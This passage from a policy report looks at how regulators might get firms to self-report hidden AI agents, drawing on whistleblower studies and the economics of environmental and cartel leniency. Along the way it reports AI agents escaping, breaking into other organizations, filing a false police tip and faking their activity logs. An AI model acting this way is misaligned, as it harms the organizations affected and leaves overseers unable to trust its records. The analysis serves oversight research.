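| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | One team saw early signs in late May; staff made the connection on July 20 | Hugging Face and the public, by July 21 | Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 |
| German wiki | The moderator saw the pages by June; researchers identified the agents in late August | Weeks before September 4, according to Reuters' sources | The European Commission, on an undisclosed date; the public, on September 5 | The researchers' report and the Reuters story |
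| Claude's break-ins at three organizations | Anthropic | After a review in July | The public, after the review | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Visa forms | Anthropic | By October | The government and the public, by October | Anthropic's own investigation |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Late September | The police, in early October; the public, in October | Anthropic's own investigation |
| Community Bank | The bank | May 5 | Investors, on May 11; also regulators and customers | The company's decision that the incident was material |

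Someone else's discovery or announcement came first in half of these cases. Even Anthropic's October report followed a summer of intense attention to escaped agents, and the company might not have searched as hard in a quieter year. The bank's filing, which came before that summer, is the only public disclosure in the table that followed directly from a legal deadline.

The OpenAI cases suggest that a discovery outside the company can prompt it to disclose much more than was discovered. The wiki report concerned one website, but within two weeks OpenAI had published a framework and disclosed six unrelated incidents, and by the end of the month it had notified dozens of third parties. It may already have been planning some of this, since its review of the July breach had begun before the wiki story appeared.

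The known cases don't show how often organizations hide AI agents, because nobody knows what share of cases comes to light. Six known cases would imply about twelve in total if half of all cases surface, but about 600 if one in a hundred does.

The visible cases are also unusual because most involve agents that left traces on somebody else's system. Agents that misbehave only inside their own company's network leave no such traces. Companies that search their records and publish the results will appear to have more incidents than companies that do neither. A rise in reports after July could therefore reflect more searching, more misbehaviour or both.

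A better estimate would require at least two independent searches of the same activity. Suppose one search found 20 cases, another found 30, and 10 appeared in both. The second search found half of the first search's cases, which suggests that it finds about half of all cases and that the total is about 60. Even 60 would probably be too low, because both searches would tend to find the most conspicuous cases. No one has published such a comparison for AI agents, and it would require a company to let outsiders search its logs.

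### Detection by victims and outside researchers

The victim of an attack has a strong reason to look for the intruder and can disclose the attack without anyone's permission. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and went public within a week. But it could not identify the attacker, and only OpenAI's own investigation linked the attack to OpenAI. A company whose agents leave fewer clues could stay silent after an attack and hope that nobody traces it to the company.

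Many victims do not know they are victims. DseWiki's moderator could see and delete unwanted pages, but more than two months passed before anyone publicly linked the pages to OpenAI. The Philadelphia police had a false tip for about as long before Anthropic told them where it came from. Community Bank's customers could not know what had happened to their data until the bank told them.

Outside researchers can connect traces that mean little to each victim alone. Von Arx and Byrd recognized the wiki's authors as AI agents by their superhuman speed and intense focus on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use in tests. About half the agents had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The wiki's public edit history allowed the researchers to rebuild pages that the moderator had deleted.

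They were lucky in several of these respects. Agents with ordinary usernames on a private server would have been much harder to find and almost impossible to attribute. This method works on the open internet but cannot detect an unsanctioned agent that reads a company's internal files.

### Detection by auditors and evaluators

Outside auditors can examine internal records that victims and researchers never see, but usually on the company's terms. On July 29, OpenAI updated its first announcement of the breach (2026) to say that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, would assess how its models had behaved. Nolan reports that the investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices, and that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week. Most of the wiki activity, which had begun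 in May, fell outside the week reviewed.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access and must weigh how hard to push. He wanted dozens of independent people with as much time and access as they needed. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford thought OpenAI's terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation. The narrow review still uncovered the agents' faked activity logs.

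Organizations that test models for a developer can also catch misbehaviour in their own systems. OpenAI later reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, noticed unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI models on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. The next day Irregular, a private testing company, told OpenAI about an incident in its own evaluations. Both organizations had monitoring in place and did not depend on OpenAI to spot the problem. But they see only the tests they run, not how a lab's staff use the same models at work.

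Ordinary employers have auditors too, but an auditor cannot examine an application that is not on any inventory. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that firms start by listing the AI tools they use and recording how deeply each is built into their work and what data it handles.

### Insiders

Employees can know about an agent before it harms anyone, and they can reveal what their managers knew. In the wiki case, the researchers showed what the agents had written, but Reuters learned from people familiar with the matter that officials had known for weeks.

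Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what drives people to come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries from 1978 to 2020. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields about the person, the organization and the wrongdoing, and gave a range where information was missing.

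| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employee of the organization at fault | At least 90% |
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Financial motives | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harm to career prospects | 43–57% |
| Reported anonymously | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organization, but more than 80% made their last report to someone outside. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about security also raised their concerns internally. If a company ignores internal warnings, its staff may go to a regulator or a journalist.

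The sample has serious weaknesses, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people who succeeded in exposing something, so it cannot show how they differ from colleagues who kept quiet. Famous cases are also less likely to involve anonymous sources, which probably explains the 13%. Whistleblowers have reason to present their motives as noble, although Beri and Baker checked those accounts against other evidence. The low share with financial motives is weak evidence about whether rewards would work, because rewards were rarely available.

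Beri and Baker recommend an office that would receive tips about the whole AI industry. It would pay whistleblowers a percentage of any resulting penalty, perhaps the 10–30% that US securities and commodities regulators pay. Employers could not legally retaliate, and people could report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. Foreign employees could receive a special visa, which would matter to those whose right to live in the country depends on their job. The office would also need enough staff to investigate tips and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

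Rewarding whistleblowers with a percentage of the fine works only if the fine is large. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000, which may not make up for a damaged career. The EU's limit is 3% of turnover, so a company with €10 billion in annual revenue could be fined €300 million, and the whistleblower would receive €30 million to €90 million. If the conduct broke no rule, as may be true of the wiki, there would be no reward. Fixed payments for verified information would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide which information was worth paying for.

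### Whistleblower law

Current law protects some whistleblowers at AI companies but pays very few. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, they may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, but it offers no reward for reporting.

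These conditions leave out many people who might know about a hidden agent. An engineer who maintains servers may see an agent's traffic but have no responsibility for safety. A safety researcher who noticed the wiki posts might have doubted that a nearly abandoned website involved a catastrophic risk. SB 53 would not have protected either of them for talking to Reuters, because it does not cover disclosures to journalists, though other laws might have.

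The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act. The directive forbids retaliation and covers many kinds of work, but it does not require governments to pay rewards.

In the United States, the main source of large rewards for whistleblowers is the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to Beri and Baker. The programme deals with violations of securities law, so it could reward someone for revealing that a company had misled investors about its agents, but not for revealing only that the agents were dangerous. More AI staff may soon be able to use that route, because Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and, once listed, would face the same disclosure rules as CB Financial.

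## When does a reduced penalty make self-reporting worthwhile?

Whistleblowers, victims and outside researchers make it more likely that a regulator will learn of a hidden agent. A firm that knows about the agent can stay silent or report it first. If the firm cares only about money, it will compare the certain cost of reporting with the expected cost of silence. A regulator can use the same comparison to work out how much it must reduce the penalty for firms that self-report.

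### The basic condition

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out the standard economic analysis. Suppose the penalty for running an unsanctioned agent is *F*, and the regulator finds any given agent with probability *p*. A firm that stays silent expects to pay *pF*. If the regulator charges a reduced penalty *f* to firms that report, reporting is cheaper whenever

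*f* < *pF*

With a penalty of $10 million and a 20% chance of detection, a firm that stays silent would pay $2 million on average, so it would report if the reduced penalty were $1.9 million. If *p* is the chance of detection, the discount has to be larger than 1 − *p*, which is 80% here. A 25% discount would leave the firm paying $7.5 million, so no firm that understood the odds would report. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small for this reason.

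A reduced penalty just under *pF* has almost no effect on deterrence. Before running an unsanctioned agent, a firm compares the agent's value with the cost of reporting it or hiding it, whichever is lower. The reduced penalty lowers that cost from $2 million to $1.9 million, so it changes the decision only for firms whose agents are worth between those amounts.

Self-reporting also saves the regulator effort. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms run unsanctioned agents and the regulator inspects a random fifth of all firms. It carries out 200 inspections and catches about 40 violators. If all 200 violators report themselves, the regulator knows about all of them and needs to inspect only a fifth of the other 800 firms, which takes 160 inspections. It still has to carry these out, because firms report only if they would otherwise face a real chance of detection.

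The saving is larger when the authority already knows that something happened and only has to find out who did it, because one confession can end the search. Hugging Face was in this position after the July 2026 attack. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large discount for someone who confesses while the police have little evidence, and a small one once the police have plenty. By then *p* has risen, so a smaller discount is enough to make confessing worthwhile. They see little or no saving where one officer watches many people at once. A patrol on a busy road, for example, costs the same however many speeding drivers report themselves.

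Firms that dislike risk also benefit from reporting because it replaces a possible $10 million loss with a smaller, certain payment. They might report even if the reduced penalty were slightly above *pF*. Kaplow and Shavell add that the same reasoning applies inside companies. An employer that is more lenient with staff who admit to theft or drug use can spend less on policing them and dismiss fewer people.

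### Punishment costs and earlier repair

Punishing a firm costs the regulator money even when the firm has confessed. Arun Malik included this cost in a 1993 model of pollution control, along with inspections that are sometimes wrong. According to Heyes's survey *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000), Malik found that a regulator using self-reporting inspects firms less often but punishes them more often, so the overall effect could be a gain or a loss.

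In the example of 1,000 firms, the regulator carries out 40 fewer inspections but has to process 200 penalties instead of 40. If each inspection costs $50,000, inspections cost $2 million less, so self-reporting saves the regulator money overall only if the 160 extra penalties cost less than $12,500 each to process. Malik expected penalties for confessed violations to be cheaper to process, because the regulator needs less evidence and the firm is less likely to fight. That may not hold for AI incidents, where even a cooperative lab's report could take experts weeks to check against the agent's logs.

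Earlier repair can be the deciding advantage of self-reporting. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) showed that firms that report always carry out worthwhile repairs, whereas silent firms do so only if the authority catches them. In the example, self-reporting would lead to repairs in 200 cases instead of about 40. For an AI agent, a repair might mean revoking its access to customer files or warning another company that the agent has taken that company's passwords. Such a warning quickly loses value because an intruder may use the passwords within hours.

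Firms also spend less on avoiding detection if they can report themselves, a benefit that Innes later identified and that Rablen and Samuel (2021) summarize in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*. For example, a lab that intends to report an incident has no reason to delete the agent's logs.

### Costs that the regulator cannot waive

The basic condition leaves out collateral liability, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Call this cost *L*. A firm that reports pays it for certain, while a silent firm pays it only if someone finds the agent. The firm therefore reports only if

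*f* + *L* < *p*(*F* + *L*)

This is the same as *f* < *pF* − (1 − *p*)*L*. When *p* is 20%, each extra dollar of collateral liability lowers the maximum penalty the regulator can charge by 80 cents.

If the penalty is still $10 million, the chance of detection is 20%, and collateral liability is $3 million, hiding costs the firm an expected $2.6 million (20% of $13 million). Reporting costs at least $3 million, so the firm stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole penalty. The regulator would have to pay the firm more than $400,000 to make reporting worthwhile. A full waiver works only if the chance of detection, *p*, is greater than *L*/(*F* + *L*), which is 3/13, or about 23%.

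A regulator can make self-reporting more worthwhile by raising the chance of detection, raising the penalty for firms that stay silent, or cutting collateral liability for firms that report.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of hiding | Collateral liability if the firm reports | Reduced penalty must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.6 million | $3 million | No penalty is low enough |
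| Raise the chance of detection from 20% to 30% | $3.9 million | $3 million | $0.9 million |
| Raise the penalty for silent firms from $10 million to $15 million | $3.6 million | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| Cut collateral liability for reporting firms from $3 million to $1 million | $2.6 million | $1 million | $1.6 million |

Raising the chance of detection usually means more inspections, better tracing of agents or more help for whistleblowers. Firms may respond by making themselves harder to inspect. Heyes gives the example of a factory that builds clean but useless "sanitized areas" so that an inspector who samples the site is less likely to find the violation. An AI lab could similarly keep fewer records of what its agents do. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections encourage this behaviour, while more thorough ones lead firms to make their operations easier to inspect.

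Threatening a higher penalty costs less than making punishment more likely, and it may work better. *Complying with Environmental Regulations* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2020) reviews an experiment in which raising the penalty deterred more violations than an equivalent rise in the chance of punishment. The participants were deciding whether to break a rule, not whether to confess, so the result may not carry over to self-reporting. Penalties are also limited, because legislatures cap them and a firm can't pay more than it owns. A heavy fine also gives a firm more reason to spend money contesting it.

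Generally, only a legislature can cut collateral liability for firms that report, and even a legislature can't make customers stay. But customers may be angrier about a concealed agent than a disclosed one. If discovery would cost the firm $6 million in lawsuits and lost business, while disclosure would still cost $3 million, the expected cost of hiding would be $3.2 million, so a full waiver of the penalty would be just enough to make reporting worthwhile.

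### When the discount is too generous

A large discount makes it cheaper to break the rule. Suppose a legislature cuts collateral liability for reporting firms to $1 million, as in the last row of the table, and the regulator waives the whole penalty. A firm can then run an unsanctioned agent, report it, and pay only $1 million. Agents worth between $1 million and $2.6 million, which were not worth the risk before, become profitable. If the regulator instead sets the reduced penalty just under $1.6 million, firms still report and deterrence hardly changes.

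*An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) tested this trade-off on 180 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each student chose the probability of an "accident", between 5% and 95%, and earned less for choosing a safer level. Students were fined $2.50 for an unreported accident if an audit found it. The chance of an audit was 60%, so an unreported accident cost $1.50 on average. In most rounds, students could also commit to reporting any accident in return for a smaller but certain fine. Every student faced every version of the rules.

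| Fine for a reported accident | Students who chose to report, out of 180 | Expected accidents | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to report | – | 92 | 108 |
| $2.35 | 38 | 83 | 96 |
| $1.50 | 79 | 91 | 82 |
| $0.97 | 117 | 112 | 61 |

The results for the $1.50 fine, which equalled the expected cost of hiding, match Kaplow and Shavell's prediction. The number of accidents barely changed, and the authority needed about a quarter fewer audits. But fewer than half of the students chose to report. Cutting the fine to $0.97 raised the share who reported to 65%, but expected accidents rose by 22% compared with rounds without a reporting option.

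Some students chose the option that cost more on average. At the highest fine, 38 of them reported even though hiding cost an average of 85 cents less, and at the lowest, 63 stayed silent even though reporting would have saved them an average of 53 cents per accident. They may have had different attitudes to risk, which Murphy and Stranlund did not measure. A regulator that wants most firms to report will probably have to charge reporting firms well below *pF* and accept some loss of deterrence. It could use the audits it saves to inspect silent firms more often, which would let it charge reporting firms more. Murphy and Stranlund kept the chance of an audit fixed, so their experiment did not test this.

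Livernois and McKenna (1996) showed in *Truth or Consequences* that when firms must report on themselves, lower fines for violations can lead more firms to comply, under conditions they consider plausible. One possible reason is that firms report violations more honestly when fines are lower, and a regulator that knows about a violation can order the firm to stop.

A regulator that adopts self-reporting may also choose a different level of enforcement, because inspections now cost it less in total. Rablen and Samuel modelled this choice for industries with few competitors. If inspecting a large firm costs no more than inspecting a small one, the best self-reporting policy lowers compliance in concentrated markets and raises it in competitive ones. If the cost grows with the size of the firm, these effects reverse. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and a lab with more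 agents probably takes longer to inspect, so the model gives some reason to expect self-reporting to raise compliance among AI labs. But the model describes firms that pollute as they produce goods, and AI labs may behave differently.

### Do the assumptions fit AI agents?

The formulas assume the firm knows about its violation, but a firm can't report an agent it has never noticed, however large the discount. Murphy and Stranlund tried a version in which students had to pay 20 cents to learn whether an accident had happened. With the reduced fine at $0.97, the number who paid and committed to reporting was 94, compared with 117 who committed when the information was free. For a large company, the cost of looking for agents could be much higher relative to the fine.

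Firms must also estimate the chance of detection, which is unknown for AI agents. With a $10 million penalty and $3 million in collateral liability, a firm that believes the chance is 10% will expect hiding to cost $1.3 million, while a firm that believes it is 40% will expect $5.2 million. The same reduced penalty could therefore persuade the second firm to report but not the first. By 2020, according to Cason and colleagues, only two laboratory experiments had specifically studied uncertainty about enforcement. In one, framed as speeding, uncertainty reduced violations. The other, on tax, found little sign that people avoid uncertain odds. Regulators therefore have little evidence on whether to publish their detection rates or keep them secret.

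The true chance of detection also varies from one agent to another. If the regulator reduces the penalty from $10 million to $1 million for firms that self-report, and collateral liability is ignored, firms will report agents with more than a 10% chance of detection and hide the rest. A firm may well report an agent that left traces on another company's servers, but it has little reason to report one that only read files on the firm's own network. The offer will therefore mostly attract the cases that the regulator was most likely to find anyway. Those reports still save effort and speed up repairs, but the regulator can't infer much from them about the agents that remain hidden.

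#### Is the penalty large enough?

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the best penalty for a silent violator is the highest one possible, which could be everything the violator owns. California's SB 53 sets a much lower limit of $1 million per violation. Suppose a lab has departed from its published safety framework and has a 20% chance of being found out. Its expected fine is at most $200,000, so a full waiver is worth at most that much to the lab. If the lab would also lose $3 million in lawsuits and customers whether it disclosed the violation or was caught, a full waiver would make disclosure worthwhile only if the chance of detection were above 75%. With ten separate violations, the lab could face $10 million in fines, which would lower the threshold to 23%.

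The EU can offer much more, because a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million. With €3 million in collateral liability, a full waiver would be worth taking at any chance of detection above 1%. The actual fine could be far below the maximum, though, and collateral liability would probably be higher for a company of that size. If that liability were €90 million, the threshold would again be 23%, even with the maximum fine.

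The agent's value also matters, because a regulator may order the firm to switch it off. Like collateral liability, this loss is certain if the firm reports and only possible if it hides the agent. The earlier example had a $10 million penalty, $3 million in collateral liability and a 20% chance of detection. If the agent would earn the firm another $5 million, reporting costs at least $8 million, while hiding has an expected cost of 20% of $18 million, or $3.6 million. A full waiver of the penalty would work only if the chance of detection were above 44%. That threshold could be far higher for a lab whose internal model is its main advantage over competitors. The regulator could remove this loss by letting firms keep an agent that passes a safety review, but firms would then have less reason to seek approval before running one.

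#### Does one report expose other violations?

A report can also draw attention to things the firm has not reported. Suppose a firm has two hidden agents, each with the same $10 million penalty and $3 million in collateral liability, and reporting one raises the chance that the regulator finds the other from 20% to 40%. The extra risk adds $2.6 million to the expected cost of reporting. For an AI lab the risk is considerable, because the logs that explain one incident may contain evidence of others. Murphy and Stranlund note that several economists have raised this concern about environmental reporting, but their experiment did not include it.

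The regulator could reduce the problem by offering leniency for every related violation that the firm reports at the same time. It should not stop inspecting a firm just because the firm has reported something. Otherwise, a firm could confess to a trivial violation to keep the regulator from finding a serious one. In Kaplow and Shavell's model with violations of different seriousness, the best policy is to inspect firms that report nothing most often, firms that admit minor violations somewhat less often, and firms that admit the most serious ones not at all. A firm that lies about what it did pays the maximum penalty if the regulator finds out.

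### Reporting when it does not pay

Some people tell the truth even when it costs them money. In *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, Friesen and Gangadharan (2012) measured this among 115 participants, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Queensland. As in Murphy and Stranlund's experiment, participants chose how much to spend on preventing accidents. They played 10 rounds without self-reporting and then 20 with it. An inspection was 50% likely and the fine for a hidden accident was 15 Australian dollars, so hiding an accident cost $7.50 on average. Reporting one cost $12, a discount of 20% on the fine, while the basic condition required at least 50%.

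Participants reported only 15% of their accidents. Almost half never reported one, and 4% always did. Conscience alone evidently did little to make up for an inadequate discount, although these were students playing for small sums. In a company, lawyers and several layers of managers may help make the decision, and it is hard to say whether that would make honesty more or less likely.

Participants reported more accidents when hiding one required a false statement. Friesen and Gangadharan randomly assigned 59 participants to voluntary reporting, in which the computer asked whether they would like to report the accident. The other 56 had to file a report after every accident, so they could hide one only by stating "I did not have an accident". The money at stake was the same in both groups. Participants reported 10% of accidents under the voluntary rule and 20% under the compulsory one. The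 difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level in a simple comparison of the two groups (p = 0.09), but it was significant in regressions that accounted for other differences between participants.

The compulsory rule had the clearest effect on people who had cheated in an earlier task. Before the main experiment, participants solved number puzzles and paid themselves a dollar per correct answer, believing that nobody would check until they had left. A third took more than they had earned. This group later reported 5% of accidents under the voluntary rule and 18% under the compulsory rule. Among the honest participants, the rates were 13% and 21%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

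Participants also took less care once they could report accidents. They chose the riskiest option, which made an accident certain, in 33% of rounds with self-reporting and 23% of rounds without it. The reduced fine can't explain this, since reporting was the more expensive choice. But the rounds with self-reporting always came last, so participants may have grown bolder with practice.

These results suggest that a regulator should require every firm to state whether it has had an incident or is running an unsanctioned agent, instead of inviting violators to come forward. SB 53 does not require this for critical safety incidents. A lab that has had none files no incident report, so a lab can hide one without making a false statement. A compulsory statement would be easy to add, but it would not replace a sufficient penalty reduction, since participants who had to file a report still lied about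 four accidents in five.

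## What does cartel leniency show?

Competition authorities have offered leniency to real companies since 1978, for offences that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while students in an experiment have only a few dollars at stake. The usual offence is a cartel, a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. As with hidden AI agents, the people involved know far more than any regulator, and the victims often don't know that anything is wrong. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has 66 jurisdictions in its competition database, and 61 of them have a leniency programme.

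### Why cartel members race to confess

Cartel leniency usually works by setting members against each other. In the United States, only the first member to confess gets full immunity, and the rest can only bargain for a lower fine by pleading guilty. In the EU, the second to confess can save at most half of its fine, according to *Heterogeneous Penalties and Private Information* (Marvão, 2014).

Suppose two firms run a cartel that will earn each of them another $4 million if it survives. The fine is $10 million per firm, and the authority has a 20% chance of catching them if both stay silent. One confession ends the cartel and convicts both firms, but the firm that confessed pays nothing. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. One firm's average result is then:

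| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | Gains $2 million | Loses $10 million |
| Firm confesses | Gains and loses nothing | Loses $5 million |

Two firms that trust each other both stay silent. If a firm thinks its partner will confess with probability *r*, silence is worth 2(1 − *r*) − 10*r* and confession is worth −5*r*. The two are equal when *r* is 2/7, so the firm should confess if it thinks *r* is above about 29%.

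A firm that hides its own AI agent has no partner, so only the left-hand column applies. If its agent is worth $4 million and the penalty and chance of detection are unchanged, the firm stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole penalty.

Economists disagreed at first about whether leniency would help, because lowering total fines also encourages firms to collude. According to Marvão's summary, Motta and Polo (2003) found that this harm tends to be smaller than the benefits of faster, cheaper and more successful prosecutions. Giancarlo Spagnolo focused on distrust between cartel members. A member can undercut the agreed price and report the cartel at the same time, taking its partners' customers while avoiding the fine. In Spagnolo's 2004 model, an authority could deter every cartel at no cost if it paid the firm that reported and imposed the maximum fine on the others. Chen and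 Harrington later argued that a partial reduction in the fine may make collusion easier.

### The American and European reforms

The US programme drew few confessions until the Justice Department revised it in 1993. The new rules were easier to use, and they made clear that a company's officers, directors and employees would also escape prosecution if they came forward. The rate of applications then rose twentyfold, according to a department official's figures cited in *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background paper for the OECD. The new rules may not explain the whole increase, because the department was also prosecuting cartels more aggressively.

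Protecting individuals may have mattered because managers who could go to prison have a personal reason to keep a cartel secret. Australia introduced prison sentences for cartel offences in 2009, and its competition authority received fewer leniency applications over the next four years. The equivalent for an AI incident might be a promise of leniency that covers the engineers who ran the agent as well as the company.

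The European Commission introduced leniency in 1996 and made it much more predictable in February 2002. From then on, the first firm to provide evidence before an investigation began was certain to pay no fine. *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) used Commission decisions from 1996 to 2014 to study when firms confessed. In 24% of the cartels the Commission detected before the reform, a firm had applied for leniency before the investigation began. After the reform, that share nearly tripled.

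Zhou also controlled for changes in the economy, other policies and each firm's record of collusion. The reform still increased the rate of applications before an investigation opened, but made no difference afterwards. A guarantee therefore seems to attract more confessions than a vague promise of favourable treatment. However, the reform also made the discounts larger, and the analysis cannot fully separate the two effects.

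### Did leniency reduce the number of cartels?

More confessions do not necessarily mean fewer cartels. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009), the best-known attempt to measure the effect, used every US cartel indictment and comparable charging document from 1985 to 2005. Discoveries jumped immediately after the 1993 reform, then fell to a level that Lapenta describes as similar to the one before the reform and Marvão describes as lower. The pattern remained when Miller accounted for the business cycle, the Antitrust Division's budget and the fines it imposed.

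Miller concluded that leniency had improved both detection and deterrence. The jump in discovered cartels suggests better detection, because the number of cartels could hardly have risen so much so quickly. The later fall in discoveries suggests that fewer firms were forming cartels.

The second inference is weaker because, as with AI agents, nobody knows how many cartels stay hidden. Miller had to assume that the cartels authorities discovered were broadly representative of all cartels, and that the improvement in detection lasted. A fall in discoveries could also mean that the authorities were not looking as hard.

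Economists have tried to get around this problem by studying how long cartels last. A good programme should quickly break up the weakest cartels. Those that the authority discovers over the next few years will then tend to be sturdier, so their average lifespan should rise. Later it should fall, as the greater risk of detection shortens the lives of the remaining cartels.

Brenner (2009) did not find these effects in EU cases from 1990 to 2003. After the 1996 programme began, neither the number of discoveries nor the average lifespan of discovered cartels rose. *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program* (Harrington and Chang, 2012) points out that Brenner's data end too early to test the 2002 reform. Brenner's results could differ from Miller's because the original European programme was too uncertain to persuade firms to confess, rather than because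 leniency doesn't work in Europe.

*Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels* (Zhou, 2011) supports this reading with data on 126 cartels that the Commission discovered between 1985 and 2011. It separates cartels that started before the 2002 reform from those that started after it, whereas Brenner treated the programme's first three years as the short run. The average lifespan of discovered cartels rose by a large and statistically significant amount immediately after the reform, as the theory predicts when detection improves.

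The European data provide much less evidence about deterrence, because only five of the cartels formed after the reform. Zhou therefore added US cases, 40 of which formed after 1993, and these were consistent with a long-run fall in cartel lifespan. So the evidence that leniency deters new cartels comes mainly from the United States, where executives also face prison.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because the researcher sees every agreement. *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* (Harrington and Chang, 2015) reviews several, including Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) and Bigoni and colleagues (2012). Leniency generally led participants to form fewer cartels. But in some of the experiments, the cartels that did form charged higher prices than cartels formed without leniency. One explanation is that leniency deters hesitant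 participants, so the remaining cartels are those whose members trust each other most.

### Who confesses, and when

Cartel members apply for leniency much more slowly than the theory suggests. Zhou's 2016 paper found that firms had filed 184 of 338 EU leniency applications, or 54%, after an investigation had opened. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall put the US share at 80–90%. By the time an investigation opens, the authority has already discovered the cartel, though a confession can still help it win the case. Within a European cartel, successive applications were 32 weeks apart on average, with a median of about 16 weeks.

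Many applicants also confess long after their cartel has collapsed. In the example of the two firms, a firm would still have reason to confess then, because silence no longer brings in $4 million but still carries an expected fine of $2 million. Confessing removes that risk at no cost. A late confession can help victims recover money, but the harm has already ended.

A leniency programme for AI agents would probably attract similar reports, because a lab has less to lose by disclosing an agent it has already retired than one that is saving its researchers months of work. Reports of retired agents could still help other companies repair damage those agents caused. But a regulator should check how many of the reported agents were still running, because the total could overstate how much hidden activity the programme has stopped.

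Repeat offenders are another concern. Marvão found that the first firm to report was more likely to have broken cartel law before. A harmless explanation, from Marvão's model, is that repeat offenders face larger fines and so gain more from immunity. A more troubling possibility is that experienced firms learn to collude for years and confess when the risk gets too high. Marvão's data cannot show which explanation matters more. Excluding repeat offenders from leniency would punish firms that exploit it this way, but authorities would also lose some of their most likely informants. Chen and Rey, whose theoretical work Marvão reviews, found no good case for excluding repeat offenders.

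The US programme excludes ringleaders, while the EU's does not. If an AI lab reports its third escape in a year, a regulator could keep the waiver for prompt reporting, so that the lab still has a reason to report a fourth, but require better containment before the lab resumes the work.

#### One investigation can prompt confessions elsewhere

Many companies belong to more than one cartel. Zhou examined 176 leniency applications from cartels with overlapping membership and found that 78 (44%) came within six months of a surprise inspection in a different market. In the full statistical analysis, an investigation increased the rate of confessions in related markets but not in the market under investigation.

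Firms inspected in one market probably confess to cartels in other markets because the inspection raises the chance that the authority will find those too. The United States encourages such confessions with "Amnesty Plus", which rewards firms already facing prosecution if they reveal cartels the authorities have not found. A lab that hides several agents could likewise disclose the others when a regulator begins to examine one.

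Marx and colleagues modelled a rule that makes firms under investigation state whether they belong to any other cartels and punishes them more if they lie. They found that the rule can reduce confessions in the other markets. This is a reason for caution about compulsory statements on AI incidents, although the laboratory evidence suggests that people report more when hiding something requires an explicit lie.

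### Leniency can weaken other enforcement

Harrington and Chang's model allows a leniency programme to affect the authority's other work, which most early models assumed stayed the same. In their model, the chance that a silent cartel pays a fine is the product of three numbers: the chance that somebody discovers it, the share of discovered cartels that the authority investigates, and the share of those cases that it wins. Discoveries come from sources such as customers, employees who took no part, and documents that surface during a merger. The authority wins fewer cases as its total caseload grows.

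Suppose outsiders discover 40% of cartels, and the authority investigates all of them and wins 75% of the cases. A cartel that stays silent then has a 30% chance of paying a penalty. If leniency applications take up so much staff time that the authority wins only half of its other cases, that chance drops to 20%. In the earlier example of a firm with a $10 million penalty and $3 million in collateral liability, a full waiver was worth taking only if the chance of paying after staying silent was above 23%. That firm would therefore report when the chance is 30% but stay silent when it is 20%.

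Harrington and Chang found that leniency is sure to reduce the number of cartels if leniency cases need few resources or if enforcement was already very weak. It can increase the number if leniency cases take as much work as other cases and penalties are low. The effects also differ between industries. Unstable cartels break up sooner because their members worry that another member will confess first. Stable cartels mostly fear outside detection, so they can last longer when that detection weakens.

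There is some evidence of this risk in practice. In 2007, a commentator quoted by Harrington and Chang called the Commission's cartel directorate "overwhelmed", with about 60 staff for 50 cartels. Lapenta cites a review of the Commission's cartel decisions between 2006 and 2017, which found that all but two of the investigations began with an immunity applicant. In Spain, by contrast, leniency applications were the basis for 36 of 86 decisions between 2010 and 2022.

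California's AI law meets some of the conditions under which leniency backfires, since its fines are low and a lab's report could take a lot of work to check. But the state does so little AI enforcement that leniency would not displace much of it. The risk would grow if an AI office came to rely on labs' reports and never built the capacity to find incidents itself.

Harrington and Chang also show why the number of leniency applications is a poor measure of a programme's success. In their model, a programme can deter so many cartels that nobody applies, and another can attract many applications while the number of cartels rises. A large number of self-reports to an AI regulator would therefore not show, by itself, whether its programme was working.

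### Why did applications fall?

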